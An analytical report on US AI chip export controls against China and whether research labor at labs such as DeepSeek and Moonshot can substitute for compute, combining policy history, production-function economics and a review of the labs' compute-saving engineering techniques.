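# Chinese AI labs under chip export controls: can research labor substitute for compute?

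## The question and the chip controls

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips, which developers use by the thousand to train and run AI models. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of these chips. Chinese developers have still kept releasing models within months of the best American ones, and many people conclude that skilled researchers and engineers can make up for missing chips.

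That conclusion spread with DeepSeek, a start-up in Hangzhou. In December 2024 it reported training a model comparable to OpenAI's GPT-4 for $5.6 million, a figure that covers much less than it seems to. In January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model that works through a problem at length before answering, and priced it far below its American rivals. On 27 January the NASDAQ index fell by more than 3%. Brookings, a Washington think tank, argued that the controls might be speeding up Chinese AI instead of slowing it.

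The gap in resources looks striking. The research group Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used about 4 × 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps used to measure computation, to train R1. For o1, the OpenAI model that R1 rivalled, Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives a guess of ten times as much, which it calls speculative.

RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) gives a less flattering explanation, attributing DeepSeek's success largely to gaps in the controls. China could legally buy chips that matched American performance, smugglers brought in others, and Washington updated its rules so slowly that companies had time to stockpile. On this account, DeepSeek is poor evidence that engineers can replace chips, because it had the chips. A good model from a lab under export controls is consistent with both explanations, so it isn't enough to show which is right.

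### What a lab does with chips and with people

An AI lab uses computation, or "compute", for three things: experiments, final training runs, and answering users. In an experiment, researchers change a model's design, data or training method, train a small version, and check whether the change helps and whether it still helps at a larger size. The final training run produces the model the lab will release. Most compute spending goes to experiments, according to Epoch AI, even at two of the smaller Chinese labs, MiniMax and Z.AI. A figure for the final run alone therefore leaves out most of the cost of developing the model.

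A shortage can affect one of these places and not another, so a lab can have an excellent model and still be badly short of compute. After R1 came out, DeepSeek had to restrict access to the paid interface that other companies' software uses to reach its models. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) gives a lack of chips for serving users as the likely reason. The problem has not gone away. In *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified*, Lim (2026) describes reports from November 2026 that DeepSeek was capping free use and cutting off long conversations.

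Research labor is the work of designing, running and interpreting experiments and building the systems that training runs on. It can save compute in several ways. Engineers can rewrite low-level code so that chips spend less time idle, and researchers with good judgment can skip experiments that would have failed. They can also find model designs that reach the same performance with fewer operations. No one disputes that these savings exist, but people disagree about whether more or better labor can yield enough of them to cover a large shortfall in chips, and whether finding them requires a lot of compute.

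Whether labor can substitute for compute affects how fast AI could advance once AI systems do the research themselves. If it can, a large supply of artificial researchers could speed up progress without more chips. If it can't, those researchers would have to wait for compute to run their experiments, like everyone else, and the supply of chips would limit progress. The two inputs are also hard to separate, because artificial researchers run on chips themselves. Epoch AI points out that the companies with the most compute can run more of the best AIs on their own research, and could extend their lead even if the gap in compute stayed the same.

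### The labs

Six Chinese developers come up repeatedly in this debate. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview quoted by AI Frontiers that money had never been the obstacle and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem." Moonshot AI is a Beijing start-up that makes the Kimi models. Z.AI, also called Zhipu AI, came out of Tsinghua University and makes the GLM models. MiniMax is a Shanghai start-up that builds language and video models. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud computing group, makes the Qwen family. In 2024 it released more than 100 Qwen 2.5 models with open weights, which anyone can download and run. Meituan, best known for food delivery, publishes open models under the name LongCat.

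These companies differ in how much compute they have. According to Epoch AI's figures, Anthropic, the American developer of Claude, spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.AI combined. Both are therefore "compute-poor", which in this report means having roughly a tenth or less of the compute of the leading labs. Alibaba starts from a very different position because its business includes renting out data centers.

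### The controls from 2022 to mid-2026

The US government first restricted individual companies, notifying Nvidia and its competitor AMD in late August 2022 that they would need a license to export certain chips to China, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. On 7 October, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that licenses exports, issued a general rule. Its announcement, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), gave 21 October as the date the chip controls took effect. The same package restricted the machinery for making advanced chips, so that Chinese factories could not easily replace the restricted chips.

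The 2022 rule covered chips that were fast at both arithmetic and exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia slowed the data exchange on its A100 and H100 and sold the resulting chips in China as the A800 and H800. Slower links hinder large training runs, which spread work over many chips that must constantly share results, but the effect was limited. US officials came to believe that such chips could "provide nearly comparable AI model training capability", as CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, reports. For about a year, Chinese labs could not buy the best chips but could still buy ones close to them. DeepSeek used H800s for R1 and for V3, the model behind the $5.6 million figure.

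The bureau closed this route on 17 October 2023. *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023), which set 16 November as the effective date, dropped the test of data exchange. A data-center chip would now need a regular license if its total processing performance, a score for arithmetic speed, reached 4,800, or if the score reached 1,600 and the chip's performance per square millimeter was high enough. The density test was meant to stop buyers from using larger numbers of small modern chips instead. Officials said the new rule would cover the A800 and the H800, according to Export Compliance Daily.

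It also stopped Chinese companies from buying controlled chips through their foreign subsidiaries. But they could keep the chips they already owned, and CSET expected them to use those stockpiles. They could also still rent advanced chips from cloud companies based elsewhere, a gap that the US government moved to close only in November 2026.

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, did much less arithmetic per second than the H800 but kept fast memory. This made it weaker for training but suited to serving users, where a chip spends much of its time fetching the model's parameters. The H20 was also China's main lawful supply of AI chips. According to AI Frontiers, China reportedly imported around 1 million downgraded Nvidia chips in 2024, while US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick expected Huawei, the leading Chinese supplier, to make only 200,000 AI chips in 2025.

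On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that the H20 now needed a license too, and on 14 April that the requirement would last indefinitely. Nvidia's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to investors, shows that the requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or its speed of data exchange, even if the chip's processing power was modest. Nvidia (2025) reported $4.6 billion of H20 revenue in that quarter before the requirement arrived, and another $2.5 billion that it could not ship. The government granted some H20 licenses in August, but Nvidia's *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*, part of its annual report for the year to January 2026, puts the revenue under those licenses at only about $60 million.

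Policy then reversed when President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, a far stronger chip than the H20. On 13 January 2026 the bureau announced in *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) that it would judge such applications case by case instead of presuming that it would refuse them. The rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), took effect two days later and covers chips with a processing score of up to 21,000, more than four times the threshold for a regular license. It requires testing in the United States before export and limits shipments of a chip to China to half the number sold for use in the United States.

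In January 2026 the Chinese government told customs agents to block H200 imports and told companies not to buy the chips unless they had to, according to the newsletter Eye on China. Washington had approved sales to ten Chinese companies, but by mid-May no H200s had been sold, as Brookings noted. In July the Chinese government began to relent. Feng (2026) reported in *Game-changer?* that it planned to let selected companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and TikTok's owner ByteDance, buy limited numbers if they could explain why a Chinese chip would not meet their needs.

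By August, ByteDance and the internet company Tencent had each received about 10,000 of the 100,000 H200s that Washington would have let each of them buy. Beijing wanted the companies to keep such hardware outside the mainland to protect demand for Chinese chips, according to a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). Nvidia's accounts show that the shipments made up less than 1% of its data-center revenue in the quarter to 26 July.

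### Why this is only roughly a natural experiment

A natural experiment is an outside event that changes one factor for some parties and not others, which lets researchers estimate that factor's effect without designing a trial. Suppose a storm cut off a random half of the labs in a city from their data centers for a year. The two groups would have been alike beforehand, so any later difference in their models would be a fair measure of what the lost compute was worth. The chip controls resemble the storm in that a foreign government imposed them and no lab chose them, but they fall well short of a natural experiment in other respects.

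The chip controls apply to all Chinese labs, so there is no exempt group in China to compare them with. The remaining comparison is with American labs, which differ from Chinese ones in pay, funding, customers and many other ways besides access to chips. If a Chinese lab keeps up, the reason might be its engineers or any of these other differences.

The controls also came in stages, and chips last for years. R1 appeared 15 months after Washington announced the ban on the H800, but DeepSeek trained it on H800s. R1 persuaded many people that the controls had failed, but it is mainly evidence about the lenient 2022 rule. It is much weaker evidence about how a lab would fare with H20s or with no new chips.

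The controls also came with warning. The letters to Nvidia and AMD preceded the first general rule by more than a month, and the 2023 rule nominally gave a month's notice, after a year in which the H800 was an obvious target. A company that expects a ban buys early, so its stock of compute falls behind gradually, long after the date in the regulation. Comparing models from just before and just after that date will therefore show almost no effect.

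Another difficulty is that in 2026 the chip shortage stopped being purely the result of American decisions. Beijing kept H200s out to build up its own chip industry, then let a few in. Analysts quoted by Feng read the change as a way to ease a bottleneck in training the most advanced models. If they are right, access to chips now depends partly on how well the labs are coping without them, which is what an experiment would try to measure. The change would also suggest that Beijing did not think good engineering had solved the problem.

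In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) compared software developers' activity in China and the United States around major US policy events. They counted forks, the copies developers make of public code projects in order to work on them, for projects related to language models. Around those events, weekly forks per project rose by 0.143 for projects associated with China and by 0.012 for American ones. Comparing the two increases removes the effect of anything that affected both countries alike, such as a general boom in AI. Effects specific to China remain, including that of uncertain access to closed American models, which would have pushed Chinese developers toward open ones even without a chip ban.

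Jin and colleagues also found that after the 2022 controls, Chinese research shifted, relative to American research, toward methods that save compute, such as compressing models and making them more efficient to run. This is decent evidence that scarcity changed what Chinese researchers worked on. Counts of forks and papers don't measure whether this work made up for the missing chips.

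## What substitution would look like in theory

Economists study trade-offs like this one with a production function, a formula that relates inputs to output. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) presents one for AI research. The inputs are research labor and experiment compute, and the output is research effort, which improves the lab's algorithms.

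Under a common assumption, a lab with a tenth of its rival's training compute can match the rival if its algorithms are ten times as efficient. So an efficient model from a Chinese lab shows that someone found efficient algorithms, but it doesn't show that many researchers running few experiments were enough to find them.

### The production function

The formula has a constant elasticity of substitution:

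F(K, L) = [γ K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

K is experiment compute, L is research labor, and F(K, L) is the research effort they produce together. γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, is the weight on compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how readily one input replaces the other. At σ = 1 the exponents involve division by zero, so economists use the limiting form K^γ L^(1−γ). For any σ, doubling both inputs doubles research effort.

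Suppose compute becomes 1% more expensive relative to labor. A lab that wants to produce the same research at the lowest cost will then use roughly σ% less compute per researcher. If σ is above 1, the inputs are gross substitutes, and the lab cuts back by more than 1%, so compute's share of its budget falls. If σ equals 1, the share stays the same. If σ is below 1, the inputs are gross complements, and the share rises because the lab can't easily replace compute with labor.

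The value of σ matters even more when a lab can't get more compute at any price. If σ is 1 or higher, enough labor can make up for any shortage, as long as the lab has some compute. If σ is below 1, the lab's compute sets a maximum on its output, no matter how much labor it adds.

### A tenfold cut in compute

Suppose γ = 0.5 and one unit each of labor and compute produces one unit of output. If an export ban then removed nine tenths of the compute, how much labor would restore output to 1?

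At σ = 2, the formula becomes (0.5√K + 0.5√L)². Cutting K to 0.1 lowers √K to about 0.32, so √L has to rise to about 1.68 to keep output constant, which takes about 2.8 times the original labor. At σ = 1, output is √(K × L), and a tenfold cut in one input requires a tenfold increase in the other. At σ = 0.5, output is 1/(0.5/K + 0.5/L). The same cut raises the compute term to 5, so output stays below one fifth of its original level however many people the lab hires.

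| σ | Output after the cut, with no added labor | Labor needed to restore output |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.43 | 2.8 times |
| 1 | 0.32 | 10 times |
| 5/6 | 0.28 | about 80 times |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | no amount is enough; output stays below 0.2 |

Recovery is sometimes possible even when research labor and compute are complements, as the row for 5/6 shows. The ceiling there is about three times the original output, but reaching even the original level takes an enormous workforce.

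The equal weights are only for convenience. Ho and Whitfill guessed in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025) that compute takes about two thirds of research spending at leading AI companies. At σ = 1, γ equals that share, and setting it to two thirds raises the labor needed from 10 times to 100 times.

People who doubt that labor can replace compute often borrow values of σ from other industries. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note on whether AI could rapidly improve itself, cites an estimate of 0.7 for labor and capital in American manufacturing. With that value, the lab in the example could never recover more than about half its original output.

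Forethought expects AI research to be more flexible than a factory that makes washing machines. Researchers can run smaller experiments, design them better and stop unpromising ones early, and the factory has no clear equivalent to these options. AI researchers gave similar answers in *Could advanced AI accelerate the pace of AI progress*, though they also expected compute for experiments to be a bottleneck.

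The note's best guess is that σ is between 5/6 and 1, which in the example means between 10 and 80 times the labor. That is fairly encouraging for a company that could run millions of artificial researchers, but much less so for one that has to hire people.

Both the borrowed estimates of σ and the formula are shaky when the ratio of labor to compute changes this much. Forethought points out that economists usually estimate σ where the ratio of labor to capital varies only about twofold. The formula also gives absurd answers at the extremes. At σ = 2, four times the labor would restore output with no compute, which would require researchers to train neural networks by hand.

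Estimates of how easily one input can replace another tend to be higher over longer periods, possibly because firms eventually invent methods suited to the inputs they have. A Chinese lab that coped badly in the first year of the controls might therefore cope much better in the fourth.

### Three ways to match a richer rival

Suppose a lab reports having a tenth of its rival's compute but produces as much research. If the elasticity of substitution between compute and labor (σ) is 2, the lab may have substituted labor for compute by using 2.8 times as much labor as its rival.

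If σ is only 0.5, the lab may instead have the same amount of labor as its rival but get 5.5 times as much research from any combination of inputs. Perhaps its managers choose better problems or its teams waste less time. This higher productivity would help the lab just as much if it had plenty of chips.

Alternatively, the lab may be no more productive than its rival and have just as much compute, of which outsiders have counted only a tenth. Outsiders may also miss inputs other than chips. Ho and Whitfill describe how research done elsewhere distorts estimates of what a lab's own inputs achieve. For example, language models use residual connections, shortcuts between a network's layers that owe much to work in computer vision. A count of the people and chips at a language-model company leaves out the effort that went into that idea. For a Chinese lab, the uncounted inputs could include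 undisclosed chips, research that American companies paid for, or the outputs of American models.

Only substitution is evidence about σ. An outsider who knows only the reported compute and the quality of the models can't tell the three apart, and each has different implications for the controls. If the labs got their compute back, output would rise from 1 to about 1.8 at the lab that substituted labor, and to 5.5 at the highly productive lab. The controls would therefore be preventing most of the output the highly productive lab could produce, even though its models looked as good as its rival's.

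Having unusually good researchers counts as higher productivity if L is a headcount, but as more labor if L is adjusted for skill. The effect of talent could be large. Forethought cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at a company were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. Their median answer was six times. When people credit DeepSeek's success to brilliant engineers, they may be describing a gain that other labs could not get by hiring more staff.

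### What an ideal test would observe

The cleanest test would assign labor or compute at random. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers different compute budgets by lottery and comparing how much they invent. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) suggests varying both labor and compute across teams. This would be expensive, though using AI agents in place of human staff would be cheaper. A still cheaper option would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

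Small changes in inputs make it hard to estimate σ, though. In the worked example, doubling labor alone raises output to 1.46 at σ = 2, to 1.41 at σ = 1 and to 1.33 at σ = 0.5. A manager's guess is unlikely to be accurate enough to tell these apart. A tenfold cut in compute separates the cases much better, so the chip controls are a tempting source of evidence. But even if nothing else had changed, a researcher would need to know each lab's output, labor and experiment compute before and after the cut.

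Without an experiment, economists can try to infer σ from what labs buy. If a lab picks the cheapest mix of inputs for a given amount of research, then

ln(K/L) = σ ln(w/r) + σ ln(γ/(1−γ))

where w is the price of labor, r is the price of compute and ln is the natural logarithm. The last term is a constant. So if an economist can see how the ratio of compute to labor moves as their relative price moves, the slope of that relationship is σ.

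This method assumes that labs can buy as much as they like at the prices the economist records, which isn't true under export controls. A lab that can legally get only 0.1 units of compute would buy more at the list price. The method therefore needs the shadow price, the price at which the lab would freely choose the amount it has, but invoices don't show it. In the example, for the lab to choose 0.1 units of compute with labor still at 1, compute would have to become 3.2 times as expensive relative to labor at σ = 2, 10 times at σ = 1 and 100 times at σ = 0.5.

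Economists faced this problem when they studied Chinese factories whose supplies were rationed by the state. Ma, Lee and Chan (2003), in *Estimating Firm Behavior under Rationing*, used shadow prices to study manufacturers between 1985 and 1988 and found that rationing significantly changed most of the elasticities they estimated. Lee, Chan and Ma (2000), in *Estimating firm behavior under rationing*, found that firms generally responded less to prices under rationing than they would have otherwise. These studies measured supply and demand responses, not σ, but they show that treating a rationed firm as if it were buying in an open market can be misleading.

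Black-market prices give a rough indication of the shadow price of chips in China. In November 2026, sellers there were asking up to $3.4 million for servers with Nvidia's export-banned B300 chips, five to six times the American price, according to *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026). The price alone doesn't show whether compute and labor are substitutes, because the estimate of σ also depends on how much compute each researcher has. Suppose that a Chinese lab pays 5.5 times the American price for its last unit of compute, and that labor costs the same in both countries. If the lab has a tenth as much compute per researcher as an American one, σ is about 1.35 and the inputs are substitutes. If it has a third as much, σ is about 0.64 and they are complements.

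It may also be the wrong price. A lab that buys smuggled servers also takes legal risks, while one with a large stockpile may not need them. 方 (2026), in *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元*, a Taiwanese news report that draws on the *South China Morning Post*, reports that resellers in Shenzhen had sold out of B300 servers by early December. Rents for B300s in China had risen by almost 10% since the ban on renting chips abroad took effect in mid-November. In the United States they had fallen from $7.72 an hour in October to $7.19. An economist who applied American rents to a Chinese lab would therefore record a fall in the price of compute while the price in China was rising.

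### An attempt to estimate σ

Whitfill and Wu applied the price method to OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They report 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, but the years they list add up to 25. They compared compute per employee with the price of labor relative to compute, and estimated σ at 2.58, which would make labor and compute strong substitutes.

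They then tried a second version in which researchers need experiments close in size to the lab's largest training runs. This version replaces raw compute with the number of such experiments the lab can run, so each experiment takes more compute as the models grow. The resulting estimate of σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra labor is useless without extra experiments.

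The results differ because relative prices moved in opposite directions in the two versions. Computation became much cheaper relative to wages over the decade, and labs increased their compute per employee by more than the price change alone would explain if σ were 1, which looks like substitution. But the largest training runs grew faster than computation got cheaper, so the price of a near-frontier experiment rose relative to wages. Labs still devoted more of their spending to such experiments, as they would if they couldn't replace them with labor.

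Whitfill and Wu see a reason to doubt the first version. If it were right, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the estimate, but the estimate changed completely. The first result also depends on how compute prices are calculated. When they used a different method, σ fell to 0.89, which implies that research labor and compute are complements, not substitutes.

The second version also has a serious weakness. Direct data on experiment compute were missing for most labs, so the paper assumes that it was one third of training compute at every company in every year, a ratio taken from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This makes the number of near-frontier experiments a constant, and without variation in that number, it is hard to estimate how labs trade experiments against labor. Forethought objects to the idea behind this version, arguing that if near-frontier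 experiments were the real bottleneck, progress in algorithms should have slowed over the past decade, because the number of them that the world could run fell.

Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, now describe the findings as inconclusive. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), by Chan, Winter and colleagues, traces the disagreement to whether experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Small experiments may not reliably show what works in a huge model, but researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small experiments. More data on wages and headcounts won't settle whether experiments must grow with the largest runs.

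DeepSeek is the only lab in the sample under export controls, but it adds little evidence because its data cover only 2023 and 2024. Whitfill and Wu compared each company only with itself over time, so those two years amount to a single change, which can't separate the effect of prices from the effect of larger training runs. The split between the two versions also appears without DeepSeek. Using DeepMind's data alone, Whitfill and Wu got 2.30 for the first version and −0.01 for the second.

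The data also can't show whether DeepSeek's researchers got by with unusually few experiments, because the ratio of one third is assumed. The prices are market rental rates, which would understate the value of compute to a lab that can't buy enough.

Even a long run of good results from DeepSeek would be compatible with the second version, which measures a lab's experiments relative to its own training runs. A lab with a tenth of the compute for experiments and training can still run as many experiments, relative to the size of its models, as a lab with the full amount. Its research would suffer only if it needed to learn what works at a scale larger than it has the compute to train.

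## The engineering record: what the labs built to save compute

DeepSeek, Moonshot and Meituan have published technical reports on how they get more out of their chips. These reports are the most direct public evidence of what research labor produced at labs short of compute. The labs chose which successes to describe, but they also release model weights, so outsiders can confirm that the designs exist and work.

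A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. A typical layer has an attention stage, which draws on relevant earlier tokens, and a feed-forward stage, which processes each token separately. The speed of the chips' arithmetic, the size of their memory, and the speed at which they exchange data can each limit this work. Most of the methods below ease one of these limits, sometimes while making another worse.

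### Latent attention

While a model writes, it stores information about every earlier token in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to process those tokens again. In each layer, the cache holds a "key" for each token, used to judge how relevant the token is now, and a "value", the information to take from it. The cache grows with the conversation, and the chip has to read all of it to produce each new token. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by DeepSeek's engineers, explains that memory access then becomes the main bottleneck, because the chip can calculate faster than its memory can supply data.

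DeepSeek's solution, introduced with its V2 model, was multi-head latent attention. Attention runs many sets of comparisons, or "heads", in parallel, and in the original design each head has its own keys and values. V3 has 128 heads, each using 128 numbers for a token's key and 128 for its value, so the original design would store 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers per token in every layer. V3 instead compresses the token's representation to 512 numbers and stores those, plus 64 that carry information about position. It can then reconstruct the keys and values for all the heads from these stored numbers. The model learns the compression during training.

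The cache shrinks by a factor of 57 compared with the original design, but by 2024 other developers had already shrunk theirs by letting several heads share keys and values. In a fairer comparison by Zhao and colleagues, V3 needs about 70 kilobytes per token, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B needs 328 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B needs 516. The saving mostly helps with serving users and generating practice answers. It does little for the main training run, which processes whole passages at once and doesn't need the cache.

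V3 also predicts the token after next, so that one pass through memory can produce two tokens. Zhao and colleagues report that 80% to 90% of these predictions are correct, which makes generation 1.8 times as fast.

### Fine-grained experts

A dense model uses all its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, on every token. A mixture of experts divides the feed-forward stage into many networks, and a router sends each token to a few of them. The model can then store a lot of knowledge while doing only a fraction of the arithmetic on each token.

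The mixture-of-experts design was several years old when DeepSeek adopted it. DeepSeek made the experts smaller and more numerous, and added a shared expert that processes every token. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), most layers of V3 have 256 ordinary experts and use eight of them for each token. The model uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token.

Routers tend to overuse some experts, so the chips that hold the other experts sit idle. Developers usually add a penalty for imbalance to the training objective, but a strong penalty makes the model worse at its real task. DeepSeek instead gave each expert a bonus that affects only which experts the router chooses. After every training step, it lowered the bonus for overloaded experts and raised it for underused ones.

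Zhao and colleagues put V3's training compute at about 250 billion operations per token, against 394 billion for a dense 72-billion-parameter Qwen model and 2,448 billion for Llama 3.1 405B. V3 outperformed Llama in DeepSeek's own tests with about a tenth of the training compute per token. This comparison overstates DeepSeek's gain over the best practice of the time, because Meta had chosen a dense design when sparse ones were already well known. V3's design also requires all 671 billion parameters to be held in memory, and tokens have to travel between chips to reach the experts.

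### Eight-bit arithmetic

Developers usually train models with 16-bit numbers. The H800 can in theory multiply numbers in the 8-bit format FP8 twice as fast, and they take half the memory. But FP8 can represent only a narrow range of values, so if one number in a matrix is unusually large, scaling the matrix to fit it can round many of the others to zero.

DeepSeek's engineers scaled numbers in small groups, so that an outlier affected only its own group. They used groups of 128 for activations (the intermediate results passing through the model) and blocks of 128 by 128 for weights. Matrix multiplication adds up thousands of products, but the H800's matrix units kept only about 14 bits of precision in the running total. In a test that added 4,096 products at a time, the error reached nearly 2%. DeepSeek's code therefore moved the partial total to more precise units after every 128 products.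 Sensitive parts of the model, including attention and the router, stayed at higher precision.

In trials on two smaller models, each trained on about a trillion tokens, the training loss (the model's prediction error) stayed within 0.25% of the 16-bit result. Speed at most doubled, and only for the matrix multiplications, so the whole run gained less.

The imprecise addition was a feature of Nvidia's Hopper generation, including the H100, which was not modified for export, so the export controls did not cause it. Zhao and colleagues point out that Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, scales small groups of numbers in hardware. A lab that can buy Blackwell chips gets much of what DeepSeek's engineers had to program by hand.

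### Working around the H800's slow links

The controls had a more direct effect on the links between chips. DeepSeek's machines hold eight H800s each, and Nvidia had cut the speed of the links inside a machine from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second. In practice, a chip could send about 160 gigabytes per second to other chips in its machine, and 40 to 50 to chips in other machines over a separate network called InfiniBand.

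The engineers began by avoiding tensor parallelism, a common technique that splits a single multiplication across several chips and needs very fast links between them. Without it, they had to reduce training's memory use in other ways.

DeepSeek then changed the model itself, restricting the router to experts on at most four machines. Without that limit, a token's eight experts could sit on eight different machines, and the token would have to cross the slow network eight times. With it, each token crosses the slow network once per machine, and the faster internal links pass it on to the right chips. This cuts traffic on the slow network by up to half.

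Even so, V3 would have spent about as much time communicating as calculating. A scheduling method called DualPipe breaks the work into chunks and calculates on one while the data for another is in transit. If all the communication overlapped with calculation, the work would take about half as long. DualPipe feeds work into the chain of chips from both ends, which requires two copies of the parameters. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) reports that later work found feeding from both ends unnecessary.

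DeepSeek also wrote its own communication code, partly in PTX, a low-level language for Nvidia chips. The code kept both kinds of link busy, but it used 20 of each H800's 132 processing units, about 15%, to move data instead of training the model.

The engineers also designed a new number format to compress the traffic. It was accurate in tests, but the H800 converted to and from it so slowly that the conversion could add 50% to 100% overhead, so they dropped it.

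Zhao and colleagues also calculated how fast a model like V3 could generate text if communication were the only limit. With one expert per chip and 32 tokens on each chip, each data exchange over InfiniBand takes 121 microseconds. That comes to 14.8 milliseconds per token over V3's 61 layers, or 67 tokens per second. On Nvidia's GB200 system, which links 72 Blackwell chips at 900 gigabytes per second, the same calculation gives about 1,200 tokens per second. Neither figure allows for real-world delays, but better scheduling could not have closed an eighteenfold gap in link speed.

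The engineers' network design could connect 16,384 chips cheaply. Because of "policy and regulatory constraints", they write, DeepSeek installed just over 2,000.

### Reinforcement learning without a second model

After the main training run, labs improve a model by having it attempt problems and rewarding good answers. They need a baseline to judge whether an answer was better than expected. The standard method, PPO, gets this baseline by training a second model to predict the score. This "value model" is often as large as the model being improved.

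DeepSeek removed it. Its method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which it introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), has the model answer the same question several times and uses the average score as the baseline. Each answer *i* then gets an advantage

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

where r_i is its score, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group. Suppose the model gives eight answers, and the only correct one scores 1 while the others score 0. The correct answer has an advantage of about 2.6 and the others about −0.4. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely, and a rare success counts for more than a common one.

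*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that dropping the value model reduces the number of copies of the model's weights held in memory from three to two. But the group's average is a good baseline only if the group is large. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) recommends at least 64 answers per question to keep training as stable as with a value model. GRPO therefore needs less memory but more text generation, which is a reasonable trade for a lab with H20s, given their fast memory.

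### DeepSeek's sparse attention and V4

In ordinary attention, each token can draw on every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation. This problem became more pressing as models began to reason at length and work through long tasks. In 2025 DeepSeek introduced sparse attention, in which a small, low-compute component called an indexer scores the earlier tokens. The model then applies full attention only to those with the highest scores.

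The V4 models, which DeepSeek previewed in April 2026, also compress the cache along the length of the text. The *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) report describes two kinds of layer. One merges the cache entries of each small group of tokens into a single entry, and the indexer then picks the most relevant merged entries. The other merges much larger groups and reads all the merged entries. Both also keep the most recent tokens uncompressed.

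In V4-Flash, the smaller model, 21 layers each select 512 entries and another 20 merge every 128 tokens into one entry, according to *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026). For a text of a million tokens, those 20 layers read about 7,800 entries instead of a million.

DeepSeek estimates that at this length the larger model, V4-Pro, needs 27% as much arithmetic per token and 10% as much cache as its predecessor, V3.2. Its estimates for V4-Flash are 10% and 7%. Most of this saving disappears on short texts, where attention is a small part of the work, and V4-Pro has more active parameters than V3.2. In September 2026 DeepSeek took compression further with *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), in which all but the first two layers read a compressed cache.

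For V4 the engineers also dropped the four-machine limit on routing and redesigned how they divided work among chips. New code processes the experts in waves, so that some calculate while others are still receiving data. This overlap made serving 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as in strong versions without it, and DeepSeek tested the code on both Nvidia and Huawei chips. The engineers calculate that each gigabyte per second of link speed supports about 6.1 trillion operations per second without communication slowing them down, and that faster links beyond that point add little. By 2026 DeepSeek had largely solved the communication problem that the 2022 rule created for it, but by then the controls mainly limited how fast chips could calculate.

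### Moonshot's optimizer and Kimi K3

Moonshot's best-known saving is in the optimizer, the procedure that turns a model's errors into changes to its parameters. The usual optimizer, AdamW, sets the size of the change for each parameter separately, while an alternative, Muon, treats each matrix of parameters as a whole. A matrix of proposed changes can be written as M = UΣVᵀ, where U and V contain directions and Σ contains the strength of the change along each one. A few directions usually dominate, so Muon replaces M with approximately UVᵀ, which gives every direction the same strength and lets the model also learn from the weaker ones. Muon computes this approximation with repeated matrix multiplications because an exact calculation would be too slow.

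Jordan and colleagues proposed Muon in 2024, and Moonshot adapted it to large models by adding weight decay, which keeps parameters from growing too large, and adjusting the size of the updates. Moonshot got better results with fewer operations, according to Pandaily's *Kimi Open Source Moonlight*. In larger models, the scores inside attention could grow out of control and destabilize training, so Moonshot used QK-Clip to limit them. It then trained a trillion-parameter model on 15.5 trillion tokens without a spike in the loss, according to *Kimi K2* (2025).

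Moonshot says in *Kimi K2* that it did this work because good human-written text is in short supply and it wanted to learn more from each token. The method also saves compute, but an American lab with plenty of chips would have had the same reason to develop it. DeepSeek adopted Muon for V4.

Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, combines several of these ideas. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, with 104 billion active per token, and its router picks 16 of 896 experts. Of its 93 layers, 69 use Kimi Delta Attention, which replaces the growing cache with a fixed-size summary that the model updates as it processes the text. These layers therefore don't need more memory or compute per token as the text gets longer, but the summary can lose details. The other 24 layers use a version of DeepSeek's latent attention, which can still look up any earlier token. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis*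 (2026) finds that latent attention also made up about a quarter of the layers in an earlier and much smaller Moonshot model, which suggests that the company tested the structure with less compute before scaling it up.

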